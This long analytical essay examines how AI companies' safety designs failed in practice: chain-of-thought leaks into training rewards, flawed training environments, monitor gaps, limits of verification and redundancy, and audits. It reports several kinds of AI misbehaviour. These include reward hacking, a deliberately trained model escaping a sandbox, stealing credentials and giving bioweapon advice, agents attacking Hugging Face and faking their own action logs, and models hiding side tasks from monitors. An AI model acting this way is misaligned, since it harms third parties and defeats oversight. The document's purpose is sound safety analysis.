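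In the same month, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 said that the company's training did not directly encourage models' reasoning to look any particular way. But a second leak, which the report did not mention, had already affected that model. Anthropic disclosed the leak on 7 April in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The reward code had received the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

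Anthropic later traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that ran its training environments, and found other problems there that had built up as the code became messier. It has not explained how it first noticed the leak. Commenters on Redwood Research's post about the incidents pointed out that two later models were also affected, Claude Opus 4.7 in 7.8% of episodes and Claude Opus 4.8 far less.

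It is unclear whether the larger leak changed the models' behaviour. One of Redwood's readers argued that it could hardly have done so, because the reward in office and computer tasks should depend on whether the model finished the job, not on its reasoning. Another replied that a reward model would naturally give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning included a plan to cheat. Anthropic's account supports the reply for at least some tasks. The company says that the reward code sometimes included preference models, which score an output by how much people would probably like it, and that this would have put some pressure on the reasoning. It does not know whether the effect was significant.

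In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. A leak could have caused this drop, but Anthropic suggests other explanations, such as early training on reasoning written by older models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also admitted privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the published results suggested.

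### OpenAI finds the same mistake

When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for these leaks, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account. OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects when training scores a model's chain of thought. It used the system to scan past runs and found that some of the language models it used as graders had received the chains of thought of several models it had since released.

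OpenAI found no clear sign that giving graders the models' chain of thought during training had made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring. Its main evidence was that seeing the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the rewards the graders produced, and that a score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was unaffected. It did not repeat the training of the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking.

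Redwood's reviewer largely accepted this conclusion, and thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these measurements to detect. Two graders that never receive the reasoning may disagree in, say, 3% of cases because their instructions are worded differently. If receiving the reasoning changed the score in another 1% of cases, OpenAI's comparison could miss the effect, which might still be enough to change a model over a very long training run.

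The affected grader scored about 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. The reviewer gives a hypothetical example in which the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader gave it a lower reward for doing so. That would be about 1 in 67,000 attempts overall (the reviewer miscalculates this as ten times as common). The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the monitoring score, which depends on other behaviour, stayed the same. The reviewer considers this kind of suppression plausible but unlikely, and puts the chance at perhaps 3%.

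OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately scored the reasoning, and all but one used more affected samples than the accidental training of any released model. The experiments did not substantially change the properties that OpenAI measured, which is good evidence about those properties. But Redwood's reviewer would have liked similar experiments on whether a model mentions rare, misaligned intentions, since training may change some features of the reasoning faster than others.

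### What it would have cost to prevent the leaks

Redwood estimates that someone should have been able to notice the larger leak in a few hours when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a process to catch such faults fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Redwood had no inside knowledge and described its account of what went wrong as wild speculation. It suspects that many groups were writing training environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments.

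The estimate assumes some simple checks. Someone could read exactly what the reward function received in 100 random episodes, which would probably have exposed the 8% leak but not the one below 0.01%. An automatic test could also change only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and compare the scores. If the score changes by more than its normal variation, the reasoning is affecting the reward.

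If an engineer costs $10,000 a week, two weeks of work cost $20,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model. Redwood's estimate was for a check on a mistake that somebody had already found, but this hindsight does not weaken its argument much. If a company had fifty such rules and each needed its own two-week process, the total would be 100 person-weeks, or about two engineers for a year, which a leading AI company could easily afford. Thinking of all fifty rules in advance would be harder.

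More broadly, Redwood argues that Anthropic's processes were inadequate, because the second leak went unnoticed for so long and the first should have prompted a wider search. It worries that a similar lapse with a more powerful system could make a company's safety assessment worthless without anyone realising. Redwood concedes that Anthropic's assessment of these models did not rely much on their reasoning being readable, and it thinks the company takes more care over the measures it does rely on. It also doubts that the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Anthropic's models sometimes think in the final answer, where ordinary training scores it, and the habits they learn there may carry over to their reasoning.

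### Flawed environments and the April freeze

A reward function can reward the wrong thing even if it never receives the model's reasoning. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Some training environments also set tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so a model can score only by cheating.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer, which was strange enough for people to notice. It had also found that it could collect a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Engineers went back to a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits, and they changed the training environments.

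The faults were less obvious in some tasks that had a later model, Claude Mythos 5, operate mock websites. The intended solution was sometimes unavailable, so the model made up data, guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's accounts. It sometimes reasoned that this was acceptable because the website was simulated. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest behaviour justified in this way in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, which would be about 2,500 episodes in a run of ten million.

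By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. An automated review covered every environment, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged, and faults were accumulating faster than people could fix them. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software that ran them. During the pause, the environments' owners tested and repaired them, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it in training again. Environments and rewards now have to follow an agreed specification, which includes technical safeguards against accidentally scoring the chain of thought.

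During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. This is a surprisingly high figure for environments that the company was already using to train its best models. The flagged environments might account for 1% of training or for 30%, because some environments supply far more episodes than others. Their faults also differ in severity, since a broken task that gives every attempt a score of zero does less damage than one that rewards cheating. The figure can't be compared with ordinary defect rates, because an environment may contain fifty lines of code or fifty thousand.

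The review also missed some faults. Anthropic found that people had dismissed some correct automated flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. It is now making flags harder to dismiss. Other faults never produced a flag. When Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough for them to count as a severe problem. The examples it missed included cases where the model did only the part of a task that would be graded. All the test examples were kinds of cheating that researchers already knew about, so the monitor may well do worse on new kinds.

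### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed environments to find out how they can affect it. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report the experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They took 80 environments from the company's real training. In each, either a model had cheated during at least one real run, or reviewers had found a way to cheat. They then trained a model the same size as Claude Opus on these environments.

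The model learned to cheat in training. In later tests, it broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other simulated systems to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader would reward it. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. In Anthropic's simplified re-creation of the attack on Hugging Face, the deliberately trained model attacked the platform in 38% of runs, while none of the eight other models tested did.

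The earlier copy had also received less training of every kind, so comparing the two models does not prove that the cheating caused the behaviour. However, the eight other models had received a lot of ordinary reinforcement learning and none of them behaved this way in that scenario, which makes extra training alone a less likely explanation. Together, these comparisons are fairly strong evidence that a high rate of reward hacking in training can make a model willing to do serious harm to score well.

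These results do not show how much flawed training it takes to make a model dangerous. The researchers concentrated on environments they knew to be hackable, while a normal run mixes fewer of these with many sound ones. Otherwise identical runs with 1%, 5% and 20% hackable environments would show whether the danger rises gradually or only above some level. The tests were also simulations, in which another AI model simulated the computers under attack. The experiment studied rewards for cheating, so it is not evidence about whether scoring the chain of thought did any harm.

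Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the real security incidents of 2026. They found no sign that their model tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. The model appeared well behaved when a test had no obvious grader and misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. This is partly reassuring, but it also means many ordinary safety tests would have missed the problem.

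### The alignment environments left out of Mythos 5

Some training environments are meant to teach models restraint. In one kind, engineers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had early versions of a few such alignment environments ready when it trained Mythos 5, but released a version of the model that was not trained on them.

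Anthropic now says it is "reasonably confident" that this was a mistake, made on imperfect information. At the time, it doubted the quality of the environments and had weak evidence that they made models lazy. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so the company chose it.

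Later evidence supports the admission, though not conclusively. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of alignment environments. It then tested the copy for biased reasoning, such as explaining away signs that a target was real. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, and the released model about 4.1. Mythos 5 had also behaved unusually badly in other tests. In one simulated hacking exercise, it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models.

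But the broader set was not the one that Anthropic had left out, so this comparison shows that alignment environments can help, but not how much the early versions would have helped. The original comparison between the two versions of Mythos 5 is also confounded, because the released version had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which might by itself have made the model less inclined to stop and check. The omission was probably a mistake, but nobody knows how much of Mythos 5's misbehaviour it caused.

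### Errors in the checks themselves

Systems that look for problems can also fail silently. Anthropic had an AI model scan its training environments for any that might encourage a model to seek power, and reported that none scored high enough to cause concern. METR learned in private correspondence that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Anthropic's staff had done a basic review of those by hand, which METR found mostly reassuring. If nobody had tracked the failures, an unscanned environment would have looked the same in the results as one that passed.

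Anthropic similarly missed a set of transcripts in July, when it searched for cases in which its models had reached the internet during the misconfigured partner evaluations. It came across these transcripts, from runs that had internet access, in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in from January, months before the earliest one it had known about. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as serious.

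### What caused these errors

The table shows which of the four causes (conflict of interest, competition, organisational bias and human error) best fits each case.

| Case | Most likely cause | Reasons and doubts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed reward sign at OpenAI, 2019 | Human error | A slip in changing the code, with nobody awake to notice the result |
| Pressure on Opus 4's reasoning | None of the four | Anthropic had not adopted the rule, so this was no attempt at the design rather than a faulty one |
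| Small leak in Opus 4.6 | Human error | Anthropic calls it a technical error and had meant to avoid it |
| 8% leak in Mythos Preview and other models | Human error, then probably organisational bias | Misconfigurations caused it, but the company had also told readers that its training did not do this |
| OpenAI's graders | Human error | Little is public about how it happened |
| Flawed environments before the April freeze | Human error, perhaps with competition | Anthropic made environments faster than it could check them, but does not blame its rivals for the pace |
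| Correct flags that reviewers dismissed | Organisational bias | The reviewers thought the environments were sound; those who reviewed their own work would also have had a conflict of interest |
| Alignment environments left out of Mythos 5 | Organisational bias or competition | A deliberate choice, based partly on a mistaken belief and partly on what users would prefer |
| Gaps in Anthropic's scans | Human error | The scans left out material that the company had meant to cover |

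The omitted alignment environments are the hardest case to classify. Anthropic had no rule requiring them, so leaving them out may not be an implementation failure. If its design was to train on whatever seemed to help, the company followed the design but misjudged the evidence. One wrong guess is also weak evidence of systematic bias. The evidence would be stronger if the company, when in doubt, had repeatedly chosen the more usable model.

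None of these cases clearly involves a conflict of interest, but that may be because the companies wrote the accounts themselves. A company can trace a leak to a misconfigured program by reading the code, but the code won't show that an engineer skipped a check because promotions depended on shipping environments. A company that did discover this would have little reason to publish it.

### Why these cases do not give an error rate for the industry

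Almost all the recent cases come from two companies that looked for errors and published what they found. If ten companies all accidentally scored the chain of thought in 5% of training episodes, but only two checked for this and reported it, an outsider would count two companies with the problem and eight without. OpenAI appeared to have avoided the mistake until it built a tool that found it.

The published figures also measure different things. Anthropic's 8% is a share of episodes, its 10% is a share of environments, and OpenAI's 1.5% is a share of the attempts that an affected grader scored. The number of incidents is unclear too, because the larger Anthropic leak affected at least three models and could count as one error or several. Those models shared the same faulty software, so they are not independent signs of carelessness.

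The bias could run in either direction. Companies that disclose errors may be more careful than the rest, so the industry's true error rate would be higher than theirs. Or they may publish mainly the serious or interesting cases, making their own training look worse than it is. Estimating the industry's error rate would require every company to run the same scan on a random sample of its training episodes and publish the result, even if the scan found no errors.

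## Whether checking can show that a design was built correctly

Companies usually find errors like the chain-of-thought leaks only when they look for them, so it matters how much checking can show. Checking for implementation failures is called verification, and checking for theory failures is called validation.

Whether a checker finds a mistake can depend on which document they start from. Suppose a company's design says that test agents must not reach outside systems. One engineer turns this into a list of network routes to block, and another programs the firewall from the list. If the list leaves out a route, a checker who has only the list will approve the firewall because it matches the list, but a checker who starts from the design will find the missing route. Verification therefore has to cover every step between the design and the running system.

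Checkers also need a rule precise enough for them to tell whether it was broken. For example, they can find out whether a person approved every payment above $1,000. But if the rule required only "appropriate oversight" of large payments, the company could argue that almost any assistant complied.

### How many samples it takes to find an error

The simplest check is to inspect a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of a model's training episodes contains an error, and someone reads *n* episodes. Each one is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one faulty episode is therefore

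1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of episodes with the error | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The top and bottom rows roughly match the two chain-of-thought leaks in Claude Opus 4.6. Reading 30,000 long transcripts to find an error that affects one episode in 10,000 is a lot of work, but that error would occur 1,000 times in a run of ten million episodes.

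The formula assumes that the inspector recognises the error. An inspector who overlooks half the faulty episodes needs about twice as many samples. Redwood Research cautions that someone auditing for the larger leak would have needed to know that the reasoning was supposed to stay out of the reward.

The sample also has to represent the whole training run. This is difficult before the first full run, because the company may not yet have a representative set of episodes. Once it does, it can check fewer episodes by sampling some parts of training more heavily. Suppose an error affects 0.01% of all episodes, but every case falls in the last 1% of training. The error then affects 1% of the episodes in that part, so 299 random samples from it give about a 95% chance of including at least one case. Redwood suggests concentrating some audits on the parts of training that influence the model most.

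A bigger difficulty is that the model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Redwood warns that training a model on traps meant to catch misbehaviour may teach it to recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests and need ten times as many samples to detect it as reliably. If the model recognises every test, more samples won't reveal the misbehaviour.

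### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers want some systems to fail so rarely that no feasible amount of testing could confirm it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a typical flight-control requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. That is about one failure in ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy of the system would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

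Testers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug, and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

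Testing takes much less time for a system that acts rarely and runs quickly. If a program handles one input a month in normal use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 16 days. An emergency shutdown program might fit this description. But someone also has to work out the correct answer to each test, which can take far longer than running it.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) finds a similar limit on how much confidence a clean record can justify. For someone with no earlier opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system that has run for *t* hours without failing will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Anyone much more confident than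 that must have some other reason, such as the simplicity of the program, and their confidence then depends on how good that reason is.

Many AI safeguards can be useful without being this reliable. If a monitor catches all of 3,000 simulated escape attempts, its owner can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of that kind. That may be good enough if agents try to escape ten times a year, but if they try a million times a year, a monitor that misses one in 1,000 would miss about 1,000 attempts.

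### What a mathematical proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input. In formal verification, people write the specification in mathematical logic and prove that the program obeys it, and a proof-checking program confirms each step.

One of the best-known examples is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can defeat every protection built on top, including a sandbox. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes two kinds of proof. The first verifies the kernel by showing that its code does what its specification requires. The second partly validates the specification by showing that it has security properties people want. For example, a program cannot gain access rights that nobody granted it, and a suitably configured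 kernel keeps isolated programs from passing information to each other.

The proofs took a lot of work. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and the team verified 7,500 of them with a proof of 200,000 lines. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 300 verified lines. At that rate, the 50,000-line sandbox component from the earlier calculation of defects would take about 170 person-years. A second project would probably take less time, because the seL4 team also had to invent methods and tools. But someone also has to update the proof whenever the code changes. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

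The proof also depends on Klein and colleagues' assumptions that the hardware works and that the start-up code, the hand-written assembly code and the management of the processor's fast memory are correct. In 2014 the proof covered versions for ARM processors but not the version for Intel processors.

Tests of the CompCert compiler show how far such a proof can be trusted. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run, so a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert over several person-years and proved that its translation preserves the program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes tests of CompCert and other compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random programs and compares how different compilers translate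 them. The tests found more than 325 unknown bugs across all the compilers. Those in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. After its developers fixed them, six years of processor time spent on testing found no further wrong translations.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in three verified research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered:

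| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept incorrect programs as proved |
| Specifications and test cases | 2 | One specification allowed a duplicated message to carry out the same request twice |

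Errors in verified systems tend to be in the assumptions because the proof rules them out elsewhere. Verification is still a large improvement. Fonseca and colleagues point out that even mature unverified systems have many bugs in their protocols, while the faulty connecting parts of the verified systems typically had only a few hundred lines. Their testing tool for those parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the results support proving the central code correct and heavily testing whatever the proof assumes.

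### Proofs written by AI, and behaviour that nobody can specify

AI could make verified software much cheaper. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs, with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but on only 27% in Lean, which usually needs more of the proof spelled out. On one kind of Dafny task, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

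AI has therefore made short proofs easier to produce, and the models of late 2026 are stronger than the ones in that test. It is less clear how much AI has reduced the work of building a whole verified system, because the test began with finished specifications, whereas the builders of a sandbox would have to decide what to prove and then test the assumptions.

Proofs suit AI authors because a proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. If a model writes 200,000 lines of proof, the checking program will reject any invalid step. The remaining risk is in the specification, especially if the model writes that too. In the payments example, the model might prove that "the approval function blocks every unapproved payment above $1,000 that it receives". This is true even of the faulty assistant, because card payments never reach the approval function. Someone who understands the rule's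 purpose therefore still has to read the statement that the AI has proved.

Most of an AI model's behaviour can't be proved correct, because nobody has defined correct behaviour precisely enough. Engineers can define exactly what it means for one program to read another's memory, because memory consists of numbered locations. Nobody has an equally exact definition of flattery or dangerous advice that works for every conversation. Companies train models on examples and scores partly because they can't write such rules.

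Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around a model. For instance, the ban on scoring the chain of thought can be stated exactly as a requirement that changing only the reasoning must never change the reward. This closely resembles what seL4's builders proved about isolated programs. A company could try to prove the requirement once for the software that passes information to every reward function. The proof would also cover errors too rare to find by sampling, but it would not help if the model repeated its reasoning in its final answer, which the reward function is supposed to see.

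### Why independent programs fail together

A company that can't prove its safeguard is correct may add a second one. If each safeguard misses 1% of escape attempts and their misses are unrelated, only 0.01% of attempts will get past both. The second safeguard would help less if it shared defects with the first.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

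The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, more than one of them tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Another possibility is that compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily and leave the shared misunderstandings.

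These were short programs for a single problem, and most of the students had little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may work less well than it would if failures were independent, but they did not call it useless. In the example of the two safeguards, if joint misses were ten times as common as the company had calculated, both would miss 0.1% of attempts, which is still a tenth of what one safeguard alone would miss.

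Redundancy works better when a system has a safe way to respond to disagreement. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever their results differed. An AI company could similarly pause an agent when two monitors disagree. This protects against any fault that only one monitor has, but not against a fault they share, and it causes more false alarms.

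### AI programs that share mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI programmers. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

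Most of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' agents. Among pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs.

Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Most of this reduction came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Voting did much less to prevent failures caused by the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

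*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote every version, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

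Both experiments tested voting, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when one AI reviews another's code. A model reviewing code may notice a fault that it would have made when writing it. A company can measure this by planting known faults in its code and counting how many each reviewer finds. The planted faults should include real mistakes that its models have made, because faults that engineers invent may be easier to spot.

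The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows how AI review can work in practice. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher describe it in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They could not read all of this in six days, so they used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis.

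The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the attackers' reasoning look better than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them, although they did not notice it lying. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

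The evidence was also not entirely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had faked some of the records of their own actions. The investigators found small experiments that were easy to recognise, but they might have missed a better forgery. A monitoring system should therefore keep its records where the agents cannot change them.

### Investigators, auditors and safety cases

Even a thorough internal check may not persuade outsiders, who can't tell what the company looked for or left out. They can get more information from an investigation that a company invites, an audit that the law requires, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The table compares OpenAI's outside investigation with the annual audits that Illinois will require of large developers of the most capable models.

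| | OpenAI's outside investigation | Illinois audit | Safety case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main question | How did the agents behave? | Has the developer substantially complied with the law? | Is the system safe enough for this use? |
| Access | Transcripts, message-board data and interviews, but not the main model | All reasonably necessary materials | Full for the company's authors; reviewers may see only what it submits |
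| Independence | Outside researchers, with a scope agreed with OpenAI | No financial interest in the developer beyond the fee | None, unless an outsider reviews it |
| Who pays | No fee; OpenAI supplied computing credits | The developer | Usually the developer |
| Publication | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | A summary and redacted report within 30 days | Depends on the company or its regulator |

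The investigation produced 91 pages of analysis, compared with 37 in OpenAI's own report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigation answered seven agreed questions about the agents and their actions. It did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behaviour arose in training, or what repairs the company planned. It is therefore good evidence about the attack, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI had built its sandbox as designed or has since fixed it.

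OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues reduced this problem by stating at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they describe. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.

The investigators' access improved over time. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts its staff had selected. After the investigators found gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. They then traced 100 random messages to their authors and concluded that the transcripts they had covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. If they had left after two days, they would have had a much weaker basis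 for any conclusion.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents, neither of which Wijk and colleagues could do. This access would help show whether a training error caused the behaviour, but METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

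The Illinois audits will be mandatory for large developers. They begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois auditor will also assess the developer's internal controls and must have technical expertise in AI safety. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that auditors may see unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form.

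An Illinois audit mainly verifies whether a developer followed its own safety framework. The law requires each large developer to write one covering subjects such as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). If a company promises to test every sandbox before use, an auditor can find that it broke that promise. A breach is much harder to show if the company promised only to test sandboxes "where appropriate". Precise promises make an audit more useful but also easier to fail, so the law may give companies a reason to write vague ones.

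McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the developer hires the auditor each year and that the fee cannot depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer. Letting the state choose the auditor would weaken that incentive.

The public, and perhaps the state, will see less than the auditor does. According to the software reseller Carahsoft's summary of the law, the redacted report goes to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, according to DLA Piper (2026). Developers must keep the unredacted version for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, which at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

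A safety case can cover both verification and validation, because it has to include arguments that the design is safe and that the system follows it. A written argument also gives reviewers specific claims to question. If a company reports that a scan found no training environments that encourage power-seeking, a reviewer can ask whether the scan ran on all of them. Anthropic's scan did not run on all of its training environments.

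But people who believe that a system is safe can write a poor safety case without noticing. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the Nimrod fleet had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to encourage the people who write them to look for dangers.

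## The argument that these obstacles defeat safe designs

Together, the four obstacles support an argument that finding a safe design for AI would not be enough to make AI safe. It has seven premises:

1. Knowing a safe design does not get it built.
2. The people who build it may gain by doing less than it requires.
3. Competition limits the time and money they can spend on it.
4. Their organisations tend to overrate their own safety.
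5. Any large system they build will contain errors.
6. Their checks will miss some of those errors.
7. Some of the missed errors will defeat the design.

The conclusion is that a company can start from a sound design and still release an unsafe system. Someone who rejects premises 2, 3 and 4 can still reach this conclusion, because ordinary mistakes are enough to make a system unsafe. Conflicts of interest, competition and bias make unsafe releases more common by adding errors and weakening the checks.

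Premise 1 needs little defence, because Anthropic knew the rule against scoring the chain of thought and its software still broke it. Premises 5 and 6 have nearly as much support, since even the space shuttle's software contained hundreds of errors that its checks had missed. Premise 5 is limited to large systems because a small program with a mathematical proof may contain no errors in the part the proof covers.

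The evidence for premise 3 is good on companies' promises but thinner on their actual safety work. Premise 4 rests on well-documented cases, but researchers mostly chose them because they had ended badly. Premise 2 is supported by a clear theory and some evidence from other trades, though no published case clearly shows an AI engineer skimping on safety for personal gain. It is still defensible as worded, because the claim is only that builders *may* gain.

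Premise 7 is the most doubtful. Some missed errors do defeat a design, as the open internet connection in Anthropic's cyber evaluations did. But the argument's importance depends on what share of them do, and nobody has measured this for AI safeguards. The shuttle's error reports suggest a share of about one in fifty, but the share for an AI sandbox could easily be ten times higher or lower. It is therefore well established that sound designs sometimes fail because of errors in building them, but whether they would usually fail, or fail catastrophically, depends on this unmeasured share.

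### When one cause weakens both the work and the checks

An invented example shows how the obstacles combine. A company makes a serious error in 10% of the AI systems it builds, and its checks miss 10% of those errors, so 1% of its systems fail. When a rival catches up, the engineers hurry and make serious errors in 20% of systems. The testers also have less time and miss 40% of the errors, so 8% of systems now fail.

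| Situation | Systems with a serious error | Errors the checks miss | Systems that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pressure | 10% | 10% | 1% |
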